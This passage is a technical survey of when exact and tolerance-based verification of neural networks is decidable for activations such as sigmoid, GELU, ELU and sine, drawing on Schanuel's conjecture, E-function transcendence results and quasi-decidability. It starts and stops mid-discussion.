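2 − 2e^x + x + x·e^x ≥ 0.

The left-hand side and its first derivative, 1 − e^x + x·e^x, are both zero at x = 0. The second derivative, x·e^x, is positive for x > 0, so the claim is true. The multiple root is at 0, the only point where one could occur.

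Achatz and colleagues implemented the procedure in Redlog, a computer algebra package for logical formulas. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* notes that no bound on the procedure's running time is known.

### Other functions and free variables

The argument about shared roots works for any analytic function f for which x and f(x) are never both algebraic, except at finitely many known values of x. McCallum and Weispfenning (2012), in a later paper with the same title, apply it directly to e^x, ln x and arctan x. They also show how to transform sentences with hyperbolic functions, Gaussian functions, or trigonometric functions on a certain bounded interval into a form the method can handle. As before, the function may be applied only to the outermost variable. The method could therefore verify a network with one tanh or arctan neuron among ReLU neurons.

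An earlier procedure is closer to ReLU verification because most of its variables occur only linearly. *Deciding Linear-Transcendental Problems* (Weispfenning, 2000) allows these variables to be real numbers or integers, and adds a block of variables that can also occur inside functions such as tanh. The integers 0 and 1 could represent inactive and active ReLU neurons. The method combines linear elimination with test points, elementary analysis and Lindemann's theorem. If an existential sentence is true, the method also produces a sample solution, which would be a counterexample for a safety query.

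*Quantifier elimination for a class of exponential polynomial formulas* (2015) gives a procedure that produces a quantifier-free formula, not just a yes-or-no answer. The input formulas allow the exponential only in the first variable, but that variable can be free. The procedure projects out the other variables, isolates the roots, lifts the resulting sample points back to higher dimensions, and then constructs the quantifier-free formula. It uses triangular systems of equations to represent sample points with transcendental coordinates. For a network with one sigmoid neuron, the resulting formula could describe exactly which pre-activations of that neuron are compatible with a forbidden output.

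### One input and many layers

Far more complicated functions can be handled if they have only one input, but the known method then needs Schanuel's conjecture. *Real root isolation for exp–log–arctan functions* (Strzeboński, 2012) considers all functions of one variable built from real constants, exponentials, logarithms and arctangents by rational operations and composition. These include every sigmoid or tanh network with one input, whatever its depth, and the restriction of any sigmoid or tanh network to a line through its input space.

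Root isolation means finding disjoint intervals that each contain exactly one root. If outputs of at least c are forbidden, we can answer the query on that line by isolating the roots of f(x) − c and testing points between them. By Rolle's theorem, a function has at most one root between consecutive roots of its derivative, so we can isolate its roots by first isolating those of simpler functions and then checking the original function's sign at them.

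The algorithm needs the conjecture for those sign checks. It may have to determine whether one function is exactly zero at a root of another, and that root is defined only as the solution of an equation. The same difficulty arises with constants, for example when a deep network's output at the end of the input interval might equal the threshold. Richardson's zero test handles both cases, but only Schanuel's conjecture guarantees that it halts. For p(z, e^z), the Hermite–Lindemann theorem was enough because all the possible exceptions were at z = 0, but there is no comparable theorem for nested exponentials.

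Strzeboński presented the method in 2008 for exponentials and logarithms, and later implemented the extended version. When all the relevant signs are nonzero, numerical calculation can determine them without any conjecture. Many individual queries will therefore still finish.

### Irrational weights and integer inputs

Irrational weights cause problems even in a network with one input and one hidden layer. If two neurons compute σ(x) and σ(√2·x), the substitution u = e^x produces both u and u^√2. *Positive root isolation for poly-powers* studies polynomials with algebraic exponents like these. The number of linearly independent exponents determines whether a problem falls in the simple case, where the Gelfond–Schneider theorem makes the paper's method complete. The theorem implies, for example, that u and u^√2 cannot both be algebraic when u is positive and not 1. In the other cases, completeness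 depends on Schanuel's conjecture.

In *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials*, Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell study the problem of deciding whether a real-valued exponential polynomial with algebraic coefficients has a real root. Such functions solve linear differential equations, and the problem is decidable for equations of order at most 8, assuming Schanuel's conjecture. Three sigmoid neurons with algebraic weights and zero biases stay within this limit, because multiplying out their denominators gives at most 2³ = 8 different exponentials.

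Restricting inputs to integers, by contrast, keeps the one-layer problem decidable when the weights and biases are rational. If xⱼ is an integer, then uⱼ = e^(xⱼ/D) is an integer power of t. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* proves that an algorithm can decide existential sentences about the real field with an added symbol for the integer powers of a fixed number such as t. The algorithm computes a finite set of exponents that is enough to find a solution if one exists. The integers can be arbitrarily large, and for a fixed t the algorithm takes at most triply exponential time. This does not conflict with the undecidability of Hilbert's tenth problem, because the sentences can express multiplication of the powers of t but not of their exponents.

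With irrational weights, two integer inputs can produce powers of two different numbers, such as e and e^√2. Philipp Hieronymi proved that the full first-order theory is undecidable if it includes the integer powers of two numbers whose only common power is 1. Verification needs only existential sentences, but nobody knows whether any such pair gives a decidable problem for those.

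## What is known for GELU, sine and other activation functions?

Most smooth activation functions in common use combine e^x with ordinary arithmetic. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, exact verification is decidable for these functions as well as for the sigmoid. The exact version of GELU is an exception, because the conjecture implies nothing about its values. For sine, decidability depends on whether the inputs are bounded and which other activations the network contains.

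The table assumes rational weights and biases, real inputs, and input and output regions described by linear inequalities.

| Activation | Structure | O-minimal? | Exact verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | real numbers with addition and order | yes | decidable |
| polynomials | real field | yes | decidable |
| sigmoid, tanh, softplus, SiLU, Mish, ELU, Gaussian, tanh version of GELU | R_exp | yes | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers |
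| exact GELU | real field with e^x and erf | yes | unknown, even assuming Schanuel's conjecture |
| arctan | real field with restricted sine | yes | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for complex numbers |
| sine, bounded inputs | real field with restricted sine | yes | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for complex numbers |
| sine and ReLU, unbounded inputs | real numbers with addition, order and sine | no | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds for complex numbers |
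| sine and squaring, unbounded inputs | real field with sine | no | undecidable |

### Activations built from e^x

Softplus is the function ln(1 + e^z), and the equation y = ln(1 + e^z) means the same as

e^y = e^z + 1.

Mish is z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)). It looks more complicated, but the logarithm disappears because tanh(ln v) = (v² − 1)/(v² + 1) for every positive v. A Mish neuron therefore needs only one exponential:

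v = e^z + 1 and (v² + 1)·y = z·(v² − 1).

The formula for SiLU, or z·σ(z), is written like the sigmoid's, with an extra factor z. ELU equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 otherwise, so its formula joins two cases with "or", like ReLU's. For the Gaussian e^(−z²), one adds a variable s = −z² and writes y = e^s.

Many programs replace GELU by an approximation that uses tanh:

(z/2)·(1 + tanh(c·(z + 0.044715·z³))), with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.79788.

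A program stores a rounded value of c, which is rational, so R_exp covers this function. The exact constant would require a formula that defines π, and Schanuel's conjecture implies that R_exp has no such formula. If it had one, π would be a rational combination of numbers a₁, …, aₙ that form a nonsingular solution of n exponential equations. We can choose these numbers to be linearly independent, so that they and their exponentials have transcendence degree n. Adding iπ to the list keeps it linearly independent, because iπ is not real, so by the conjecture, the degree must be at least n + 1. But the only new numbers are iπ and e^(iπ) = −1, and neither increases the degree.

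The unconditional algorithm for one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons does not work for every function in this group, because it requires the inputs to appear only inside exponentials, and SiLU also multiplies by its argument z. For ELU, verification seems to be as hard as Tarski's problem even with a single hidden layer. The following argument, like the earlier one for tanh, is an original calculation that no referee has checked.

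ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so an ELU neuron can pass on any bounded number if we add a constant before it and subtract the constant afterwards. For a ≤ 0, another ELU neuron computes e^a − 1. A query can therefore force u = e^a, v = e^b and w = e^(a+b), so that w = uv for any u and v between 0 and 1. Shifting and scaling extend this to all bounded factors. The calculation for tanh reduced Tarski's problem to bounded products and exponentials of this kind, so ELU neurons can replace both the tanh and the ReLU neurons used there.

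### The error function

The exact GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z:

GELU(z) = (z/2)·(1 + erf(z/√2)), where erf(z) = (2/√π)·∫₀^z e^(−t²) dt.

At z = 1, the exact GELU is about 0.84134 and its tanh approximation is about 0.84119. An exact proof about a network that uses one of these functions therefore does not carry over automatically to the same network with the other.

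The derivative of erf is (2/√π)·e^(−z²), and the derivative of e^(−z²) is −2z·e^(−z²). The two functions therefore form a Pfaffian chain, so the real field with e^x and erf is o-minimal by Wilkie's 1999 theorem. Because GELU is defined using erf, a GELU network's classification can change only finitely many times along any line through its input space.

A decision procedure for the real field with GELU would also answer Tarski's question. Dividing GELU(z) by z gives the normal distribution function. The derivative of that function, divided by its value at 0, is e^(−z²/2). A first-order formula can express the limit that defines a derivative, so the real field with GELU defines the exponential function.

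To decide queries, an algorithm must recognize when a combination of such values is exactly zero. Schanuel's conjecture covers only numbers and their exponentials. *Irrationality and transcendence of values of special functions* (Waldschmidt, 2017) points out that no general theorem determines which functions take transcendental values at algebraic points, so number theorists study particular classes. The relevant class is the E-functions, which Carl Ludwig Siegel introduced in 1929.

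An E-function is a power series a₀ + a₁w + a₂w²/2! + a₃w³/3! + … with algebraic coefficients aₙ. It has to satisfy a linear differential equation with polynomial coefficients, and the aₙ and their common denominators may grow only about as fast as a fixed power Cⁿ. The exponential function is an example. The function e^(−z²) is not, because its coefficients grow too fast, but a change of variable solves the problem. Let

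F(w) = 1 + w/3 + w²/10 + …, with general term wⁿ/(n!·(2n + 1)).

This is an E-function, and ∫₀^z e^(−t²) dt = z·F(−z²).

The Siegel–Shidlovskii theorem, from the 1950s, concerns E-functions that together satisfy a system of linear differential equations. At every nonzero algebraic point where the system has no singularity, the values of these functions have the same transcendence degree as the functions have over the rational functions. *Effective algebraic independence of values of E-functions* (2019) explains that a later refinement shows every polynomial relation between the values comes from a relation between the functions.

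F satisfies 2w·F′ = e^w − F, so F and e^w form such a system, and its only singularity is at 0. The two functions are algebraically independent, so F(α) and e^α are also algebraically independent for every nonzero algebraic α. In particular, F(−1) = ∫₀¹ e^(−t²) dt ≈ 0.7468 is transcendental.

The factor 2/√π takes erf(1) beyond the theorem. F(−1) and √π are both transcendental, but their quotient could still be rational, and no published proof seems to rule this out. Suppose that erf(1) were algebraic. Then

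π = (2·F(−1)/erf(1))²

would also be a value of an E-function at an algebraic point, because such values, called E-values, form a ring that contains all algebraic numbers. Number theorists expect that π is not an E-value but have not proved it.

The same difficulty affects a single GELU neuron. GELU(1) equals ½ + F(−½)/√(2π), and no known theorem guarantees that this number is irrational. More generally, the output of one GELU layer at a rational input has the form

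A + V/√(2π),

where A is rational and V is a sum of E-values with rational coefficients. The algorithm in *Effective algebraic independence of values of E-functions* finds all polynomial relations between E-values, so it can determine whether V is 0. If it is, only two rational numbers remain to compare. Otherwise, one calculates digits of the output until it differs from the threshold r. This calculation can run forever only if V = (r − A)·√(2π), and in that case π would be an E-value. If π is not an E-value, a computer can therefore always compare the output of one GELU layer at a rational input with a rational threshold.

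*Exceptional values of E-functions at algebraic points* (2017) and *Minimization of differential equations and algebraic values of E-functions* (2022) give algorithms that list every algebraic point at which an E-function takes an algebraic value. For F, the only such point is 0. *Values of E-functions are not Liouville numbers* (2023) limits how closely algebraic numbers can approximate an E-value. Neither kind of result applies to comparisons with √(2π), because √(2π) is not algebraic.

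### Exponential periods

A broader conjecture would settle the same comparison directly. In the definition of Maxim Kontsevich and Don Zagier, which *Une introduction aux périodes* (2022) states, an exponential period is a number whose real and imaginary parts are integrals of e^f·g. Here f and g are rational functions with rational coefficients, and polynomial inequalities with rational coefficients describe the region of integration. The number √π is one, since it is the integral of e^(−x²) over the whole line. The question whether erf(1) = r then becomes an equation between two exponential periods:

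∫₀¹ e^(−t²) dt = r·∫₀^∞ e^(−t²) dt.

Kontsevich and Zagier conjectured that if two integrals for ordinary periods (the case f = 0) have the same value, then one can be transformed into the other using three rules of calculus: linearity, change of variables and Stokes's formula. *On Positivity and Minimality for Second-Order Holonomic Sequences* (2020) notes that this would make equality of periods decidable, and that Kontsevich and Zagier predicted the same for exponential periods. An algorithm could search for a transformation while calculating digits, much as Richardson's zero test searches for algebraic identities.

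This would be enough for one GELU layer at a rational input, but probably not for a second layer. The value GELU(GELU(1)) contains an integral from 0 to GELU(1)/√2, and polynomial inequalities with rational coefficients can describe that endpoint only if it is algebraic. Queries that leave the input free raise a similar problem, since we may know the input that decides the query only as the solution of some equations.

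Javier Fresán and Peter Jossen have extended Grothendieck's period conjecture to exponential periods, according to *On Siegel's problem for E-functions* (2019). A more general version that allowed transcendental endpoints of integration might do for erf what Schanuel's conjecture does for e^x, but nobody seems to have derived a decision procedure from such a conjecture. The subject is still young, and *Periods of E-operators* (2026) aims to lay foundations for studying E-values and exponential periods together.

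One general upper bound applies to GELU without assuming any conjecture. Hankala and colleagues prove their bound, the third level of the arithmetical hierarchy, for existential sentences with any effectively continuous functions. A function is effectively continuous if an algorithm can turn small intervals around its arguments into correspondingly small intervals around its value. Examples include erf, arctan and sine.

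### Arctan

Arctan has an S-shaped graph like tanh, but its definition involves trigonometric functions. For y between −π/2 and π/2, y = arctan z exactly when sin y = z·cos y, so sine and cosine on a bounded interval are enough to define arctan on the whole line. The resulting structure is o-minimal because it uses only restricted analytic functions.

For one arctan layer at a rational input, an algorithm can test equality with a rational threshold without any conjecture. The value arctan z is the imaginary part of ln(1 + iz), so the layer's output, apart from its rational bias, is a combination of logarithms of algebraic numbers. By Baker's theorem, such a combination is either 0 or transcendental, so we only need to check whether it is 0. This reduces to multiplying complex numbers. For example,

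arctan(1/2) + arctan(1/3) − arctan(1) = 0,

because (2 + i)(3 + i) = 5 + 5i, which has the same direction as 1 + i.

### Sine on the whole line

Unlike every function above, sine on an unbounded domain has infinitely many isolated zeros, so the structure is not o-minimal. With multiplication, sine can also define the integers. The number π is the only y with sin y = 0 and 3 < y < 4, and x is an integer exactly when sin(π·x) = 0. (Hankala and colleagues write 2π instead of π, which also admits half-integers such as ½.) Existential sentences can then state that a polynomial equation has an integer solution. Deciding whether such a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable.

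Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can determine whether a function of a single real variable x is ever negative, if the function can be any built from x, e^x, sin x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and composition. One variable can replace several because the pair x·sin x and x·sin(x³) comes arbitrarily close to every pair of real numbers as x grows. Hilbert's tenth problem was still open, so Richardson relied on an earlier theorem about integer equations with exponentials. After Yuri Matiyasevich completed the solution in 1970, B. F. Caviness observed that e^x and ln 2 were no longer needed. P. S. Wang showed in 1974 that no algorithm can determine whether such a function has a root either.

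In 2003, Miklós Laczkovich removed π from these theorems and simplified the functions. The theorems hold even for functions built by adding and multiplying integers, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x·sin(xⁿ)), where n is any positive integer. Hankala and colleagues use this to show that existential sentences about sine are undecidable even if they contain only strict inequalities, so the undecidability does not depend on boundary cases. One can replace an equation P = 0 with integer unknowns by the condition that P lies strictly between −1 and 1 very close to an integer point, because P takes only integer values at integer points.

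*Undecidable problems* (2012) contrasts Richardson's functions with those built from polynomials and e^x alone, for which Schanuel's conjecture would provide an algorithm. Richardson's theorem requires sine, so it does not apply to the sigmoid. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) cites the theorem when explaining why training with sigmoid neurons might not belong to ∃ℝ. Membership is unclear, but R_exp is o-minimal, so the integers cannot be defined in it and the argument for sine does not work there.

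### Training and verifying sine networks

Hankala and colleagues deduce that training is undecidable for networks with sine and identity neurons. The weights are unknown real numbers without bounds. If a training example feeds 1 through a connection of weight w into a sine neuron and has target 0, w must be a multiple of π. Other examples multiply and add weights, as in the reduction for the sigmoid, so a set of weights with zero error can encode an integer solution of a polynomial equation. The same proof works for any other periodic activation that lets an existential formula define the natural numbers.

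They suggest that this explains why experiments had found sine networks hard to train, citing Lapedes and Farber (1987). The evidence for this is weak, since the theorem requires an error of exactly 0 and ordinary training does not.

In verification the weights are fixed rational numbers, so the theorem about training does not apply. There seems to be no published theorem about verifying sine networks with unbounded inputs, but two results follow from what is known about the corresponding structures.

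If the network may also contain squaring neurons, exact verification is undecidable, even when all the weights are rational. Squaring neurons can multiply two inputs, so a query can take an input p between 3 and 4 and require that sin p = 0 and that sin(p·xᵢ) = 0 for every other input xᵢ. This forces the xᵢ to be integers. Further squaring neurons compute a polynomial in the xᵢ, and the output region requires its value to be 0.

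If Schanuel's conjecture is true, exact verification is decidable for networks with only sine and ReLU neurons, even with unbounded inputs. *Decidability bounds for Presburger arithmetic extended by sine* (Blanchard and Hieronymi, 2022) proves, assuming the conjecture, that the theory of the real numbers with addition, order and sine is decidable. The paper does not mention neural networks, but the result applies to them because the formula for such a network multiplies unknowns only by rational constants, and this multiplication can be expressed by repeated addition.

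Their proof represents every real number as a + 2πk, where the remainder a lies between −π and π and k is an integer. Sine depends only on a. To add two numbers, one adds their remainders and their integers, and carries 1 or −1 if the sum of the remainders leaves the interval. If x = a + 2πk, for instance, the integer for the pre-activation 2x is 2k, 2k + 1 or 2k − 1. Every sentence then splits into finitely many combinations of a sentence about the remainders and a sentence about the integers. The first kind uses sine only on a bounded interval, and the second belongs to Presburger arithmetic. Multiplication would prevent this separation because (a + 2πk)·(b + 2πm) mixes remainders with integers.

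Blanchard and Hieronymi's main theorem is that, assuming Schanuel's conjecture, existential sentences about integers with addition, order and nested sines are decidable, so verifying sine networks with integer inputs is decidable too. Sentences with four alternating blocks of quantifiers are undecidable. An algorithm by Hirokazu Anai and Volker Weispfenning, which doesn't rely on the conjecture, decides existential sentences in which all the sines have the same argument, so it can verify networks with one sine neuron.

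The theorem about integers fails if the natural logarithm replaces sine, so no algorithm can exactly verify all NLReLU networks with integer inputs. The proof by Isac and colleagues uses logarithms to express products of positive integers in a query, and the input region to express sums. Products and sums are enough to encode Hilbert's tenth problem with a single hidden layer.

### Sine on a bounded box

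If every input is bounded, the formula needs sine only on some interval from −M to M, and sine restricted to such an interval is definable in an o-minimal structure. The number of pieces is then finite, but it can be large. For example, sin(1000x) has 319 zeros on the interval from 0 to 1.

If Schanuel's conjecture is true, these queries are decidable. The known proof needs the conjecture for complex numbers, not just real ones, because sine is a combination of the complex exponentials e^(ix) and e^(−ix). *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) states the theorem for the full exponential function together with sine and cosine on the interval from 0 to n, for any n. The theorem therefore also covers bounded-input networks that mix sine with sigmoid, arctan or SiLU neurons.

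Papers usually credit this theorem to Macintyre and Wilkie, although their 1996 article does not state it explicitly, as Blanchard and Hieronymi note. In a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Marker (2003) still called the question open for sine on the interval from −1 to 1. Van den Dries, in comments forwarded to the same list, thought the full complex conjecture should suffice. He had not checked the details, but guessed that Macintyre and Wilkie's argument would work when combined with the proof that the larger structure is model complete. Blanchard and Hieronymi cite a later paper for the theorem and use it without proving it again.

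## What changes when a margin of error is allowed?

If a network's inputs are bounded, a simple algorithm answers every query that compares the network's output with a threshold, except when the largest output equals the threshold. The algorithm does not rely on any unproven conjecture, and it works for any activation function that a computer can calculate to any desired precision, including GELU and sine. If we accept either answer when the largest output is close to the threshold, the algorithm always halts, but the problem remains NP-complete.

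### Two searches

Let f(x) be the output of a network on a closed box, where each input lies in an interval that includes its rational endpoints. Since f is continuous, it has a largest value M on the box. Suppose outputs of at least c are forbidden, where c is rational. The algorithm runs two searches in parallel.

- The safety search divides the box into cells. For each cell, it calculates an interval that is certain to contain every output on that cell. If all these intervals lie below c, the network is safe. Otherwise, the search halves the cells and tries again.
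- The violation search goes through the inputs with rational coordinates and calculates f at each of them to more and more digits. If the digits prove that f(x) > c for some x, the network is unsafe.

If M < c, the safety search halts. The intervals become narrower as the cells shrink, and each contains at least one actual output, which is at most M. Once every interval is narrower than c − M, none of them can reach c.

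If M > c, the violation search halts, because f exceeds c at some input and, by continuity, at all nearby inputs in the box, some of which are rational.

If M = c, neither search halts, because no output exceeds c and the cell containing an input whose output is c always has an interval that reaches c.

The algorithm eventually proves every safe network safe, even one with a margin of only 10^(−1000). It fails only for unsafe networks whose largest output M is exactly c. If only outputs above c are forbidden, a network with M = c is safe, but the algorithm never proves it. If another algorithm could detect when M = c, running it first would make every such query decidable.

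The activation doesn't need a bounded slope. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) uses a standard theorem that every computable function on a closed, bounded region has a computable modulus of continuity, which means an algorithm can calculate how close two inputs must be for their outputs to agree within a given error. For example, √|x| is infinitely steep at 0, but two inputs within 10^(−20) of each other always have outputs within 10^(−10) of each other.

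### The running example

On the interval from 0 to 1, f(x) = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) reaches its maximum of 0 only at x = 1. So f ≤ 0 throughout the interval, but the safety search never proves it.

Checking f at 25 points is enough to prove that f ≤ 0.01. The slope of the sigmoid lies between 0 and ¼, so the slope of f, which is 2σ′(2x − 1) − σ′(x), lies between −¼ and ½. If we divide the interval into 25 equal cells, each point is at most 0.02 from the midpoint of its cell, so f at that point exceeds f at the midpoint by at most ½ · 0.02 = 0.01. A calculation shows that f is negative at all 25 midpoints, so f ≤ 0.01 everywhere on the interval.

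For the threshold 0, smaller cells do not help. Let h be half the width of the last cell. The value of f at its midpoint is about −0.2h, and the slope bound adds 0.5h, so the upper bound is about 0.3h, which is positive however small h is.

The exact method for networks with one hidden layer does prove the claim, because it works with the formula for f. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski, 2013) shows why a method relying only on enclosing intervals cannot always do the same. Suppose a program concludes that f ≤ 0 after calculating finitely many intervals, each slightly wider than necessary. Then f plus some small positive constant fits into the same intervals, so the program would draw the same conclusion about that function, although its largest value is positive.

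### How many cells?

Suppose that a network has d inputs between 0 and 1, and that changing every input by at most s changes the output by at most K·s. If we divide each side of the box into n parts, every point is within 1/(2n) of the centre of its cell in each coordinate. The output is then at most K/(2n) above its value at the centre. With a margin of m = c − M, the safety search needs n to be about K/(2m), so the total number of cells is about

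(K/(2m))^d.

In the running example, K = ½ and m = 0.01 give 25 cells. With ten inputs and the same K and m, there are about 10^14 cells. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, there are about 10^1096. Halving the margin multiplies the number of cells by 2^d for d inputs.

K can also be very large, because the slope bounds of successive layers multiply. In a chain of 20 sigmoid neurons with weight 8, each neuron contributes a factor of 8 · ¼ = 2, so K is about a million.

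*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) reduces the number of evaluations by choosing the points one at a time. To bound a function of one input from above, we draw lines upward from each calculated point, with slopes K and −K. The function lies below these lines, which together form a saw-tooth. We next evaluate the function at the point under the peak of the highest tooth.

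In the running example, f(0) ≈ −0.231 and f(1) = 0. The lines from these two points meet at x ≈ 0.731, at a height of 0.134, and f is about −0.062 there. Evaluating f at this point replaces the tooth with two lower ones, each with a height of about 0.036, halfway between 0.134 and −0.062. If we continue this way, seven evaluations are enough to prove that f ≤ 0.01.

For several inputs, Ruan and colleagues nest the searches, so each evaluation in the search over one input requires a complete search over the next. Because the numbers of evaluations multiply, the total is still exponential in d, although the errors only add up. In their tests on handwritten digits, they let only eight pixels vary at a time. For one image of a zero, they report that no change to those pixels could reduce the network's confidence below 74.36%, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

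To speed up the search, they suggest replacing K by the steepest slope observed so far, multiplied by a factor greater than 1. They argue that this estimate eventually exceeds the true bound. But a search stops after finitely many points, and the function could have a narrow peak between them, so a result that relies on the estimate is not a proof.

No algorithm is likely to avoid the exponential growth in d. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any constant factor takes time N^(cd) for some positive c, where N is the size of the query, even if the number of layers is fixed at two or more. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Approximation within a constant factor is more demanding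 than approximation within a fixed margin, because it has to distinguish a maximum of 0 from every positive maximum, however small.

### Quasi-decidability

Franek and colleagues call a sentence robust if its truth value stays the same whenever we change its functions by less than some positive ε. A class of sentences is quasi-decidable if an algorithm halts with the correct answer on every robust sentence in it. On other sentences the algorithm may run forever, but it must never give a wrong answer.

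For example, the sentence "sin x = 0 for some x between −1 and 1" is robust, because the sine changes sign there and a slightly different function would too. The sentence "sin x = 1 for some x between 1 and 2" is true but not robust, because lowering the sine by any amount makes it false. Similarly, a network query is robust exactly when M ≠ c, since a change of less than |M − c| cannot move the largest output across the threshold. The two searches therefore show that threshold queries on a closed box are quasi-decidable.

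Franek and colleagues' theorem also covers equations and allows "for all" quantifiers before the existential ones. All variables must range over closed, bounded intervals, and all conditions must use = or ≥. Every false sentence in this class is robust, for the same reason that every safe network has a positive margin.

### Why equations are harder

An algorithm can confirm that an inequality f(x) > 0 has a solution by calculating f at one suitable rational point. For an equation, calculating digits cannot show that f is exactly zero, so the algorithm has to infer that a solution exists from the values of f at other points. For one equation in one unknown, it can look for a change of sign. This works for x³ = 0, where the Newton test from the Macintyre–Wilkie procedure fails because the derivative is zero at the solution. It does not work for x² = 0, but that equation is not robust, since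 x² + ε = 0 has no real solution for any ε > 0.

For n equations in n unknowns, Franek and colleagues use the topological degree, an integer that generalizes the change of sign. With two equations, f(x) is a point in the plane, and the degree is the number of times f(x) goes around the origin as x moves once around the edge of a disc. If the degree is not zero, the equations have a solution inside the disc, and they still have one if we change the functions slightly. Conversely, Franek and colleagues show that every robust solution lies in some region whose degree is not zero, so a search through finer and finer grids will find it.

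This can confirm some queries that look like boundary cases. For example, the query on the tanh network that encodes x + x = y and x·y = 1 imposes three equations on three inputs, and only one set of input values satisfies them. That solution is robust when the equations are kept as a system. The query would be a boundary case if we combined them into a single inequality, such as one requiring a sum of squares to be at most 0.

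The theorem applies only to formulas with at least as many equations as variables, or with no equations at all, so whether it covers a network query depends on how we write the query. The formula for the running example has six variables and only five equations, so the theorem does not cover it. If we substitute the neurons' equations into one another, only the condition f(x) ≥ 0 with x between 0 and 1 remains, and the theorem applies. If the query asks for particular output values, equations remain even after the substitution.

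With more unknowns than equations, robustness itself can be undecidable. Franek and Krčál (2014), in *Robust Satisfiability of Systems of Equations*, study functions that are linear on each of finitely many line segments, triangles or higher-dimensional simplices. Linear programming can determine whether such a system has a solution. Franek and Krčál ask whether it still has one after every continuous change of size at most α. They prove that:

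- an algorithm can decide this if there are at most two equations or an even number of them, or if the dimension of the domain is at most 2n − 3, where n is the number of equations;
- no algorithm can decide it for odd n greater than 2 when the dimension of the domain is 2n − 2.

The smallest undecidable case has three equations on a four-dimensional domain.

The proof uses the region where the size of f(x) is at most α. On the edge of this region, the size is exactly α, so the values of f lie on a sphere. A small change to f can remove all solutions exactly when f can be extended continuously from the edge to the whole region without its values leaving the sphere. For one equation, the sphere consists of the two numbers α and −α, so no continuous extension exists on an interval where f is α at one end and −α at the other. For three equations, the sphere is an ordinary one, and topologists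 have shown that no algorithm solves the extension problem in general.

Some of these domains have complicated shapes. Franek and Krčál left open the case of equations alone on boxes, but proved that systems of equations and inequalities are undecidable in this sense even on boxes. These results do not affect ordinary robustness checks, which contain no equations after the substitution.

### Accepting either answer near the threshold

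A small change to the violation search makes the algorithm halt on every query. The search now looks for an output above c − δ instead of above c, where δ is a positive number we choose. The safety search halts if M < c, and the modified violation search halts if M > c − δ. At least one of these conditions always holds. If both hold, either search may finish first.

In the running example with c = 0 and δ = 0.01, the violation search can stop at x = 0.96, where f(x) is about −0.008. This point proves that the network's output comes within 0.01 of the threshold, but it is not a counterexample to f ≤ 0.

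Gao and colleagues prove that this kind of relaxation makes the problem decidable for every sentence with computable functions and bounded quantifiers, including sentences that mix "for all" and "there exists". δ-complete solvers are based on this principle.

The algorithm halts only because there is a range in which we accept either answer, so moving the threshold alone is not enough. Isac and colleagues describe the tolerant problem as deciding whether some output is at least −ε instead of at least 0. This is still an exact question, with its boundary case at −ε, and adding ε to the output bias turns it into the original question.

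Bournez and colleagues define such a range for networks with several outputs. The correct answer is "yes" if some output lies within δ of the target region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. An algorithm may assume that one of these two cases holds.

### NP-completeness

Ruan and colleagues claimed in 2018 that verification with an error tolerance is NP-complete for all networks with bounded slopes, and Isac and colleagues cite this result. Sälzer and Lange, who repaired a flawed proof by Katz and colleagues, write that Ruan and colleagues' proof is also flawed, though they do not doubt the claim itself.

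To prove membership in NP, Ruan and colleagues guess which inputs need to change, and in what order, and then optimize them one by one. This method can miss the maximum. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) − |x₁ − x₂| equals 1 at (1, 1), but changing either input alone from (0, 0) reduces it. A nested search would find the maximum but could take exponential time.

Their hardness proof has a gap too. It turns a 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network and states that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the output can never be 0. But a satisfiable formula can have assignments that don't satisfy it, and these give the output 0. Asking for the smallest output instead repairs the proof. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the smallest output is at most −1 for a satisfiable formula, while the output is 0 everywhere for an unsatisfiable one. The problem is therefore hard even with a constant tolerance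 such as ¼.

Bournez and colleagues prove membership in NP using an input as the certificate. This input can be rounded, whereas an exact one might need infinitely many digits. Although K can grow exponentially with the number of layers, a polynomial number of digits keeps the total error below δ/4. The checker calculates the output and accepts if its distance from the target region is at most 3δ/2. The calculated distance is at most 5δ/4 when the answer is "yes" and more than 7δ/4 when it is "no".

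They also prove that the problem is NP-hard when no layer has more than six neurons. They start from ReLU networks of width 4, for which verification is already NP-hard with a constant gap, and use neurons with the new activation to imitate each ReLU neuron. Four neurons carry the current values forward, and two more approximate the ReLU function. To carry a value x forward, a tanh neuron can compute tanh(hx)/h for a small h. With h = 0.01, for example, x = 1 becomes about 0.99997.

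The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU, ELU, softplus, arctan and many other activations. Each must be continuous and not polynomial, be smooth near some point where its derivative is nonzero, and have values and slope bounds that can be computed quickly. Exact verification of GELU networks might be undecidable even if Schanuel's conjecture is true, but verification with a tolerance is no harder for them than for ReLU networks.

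Restricting the network to a single input does not make the problem easy either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks of width 4 with one input between 0 and 1. It uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the corresponding network's smallest output is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and nearly m/8 or more in the other case. Since this gap is large and the number of cells needed for a single input is only about K divided by twice the margin, the difficulty must come from K, which can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

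### Unlimited iteration

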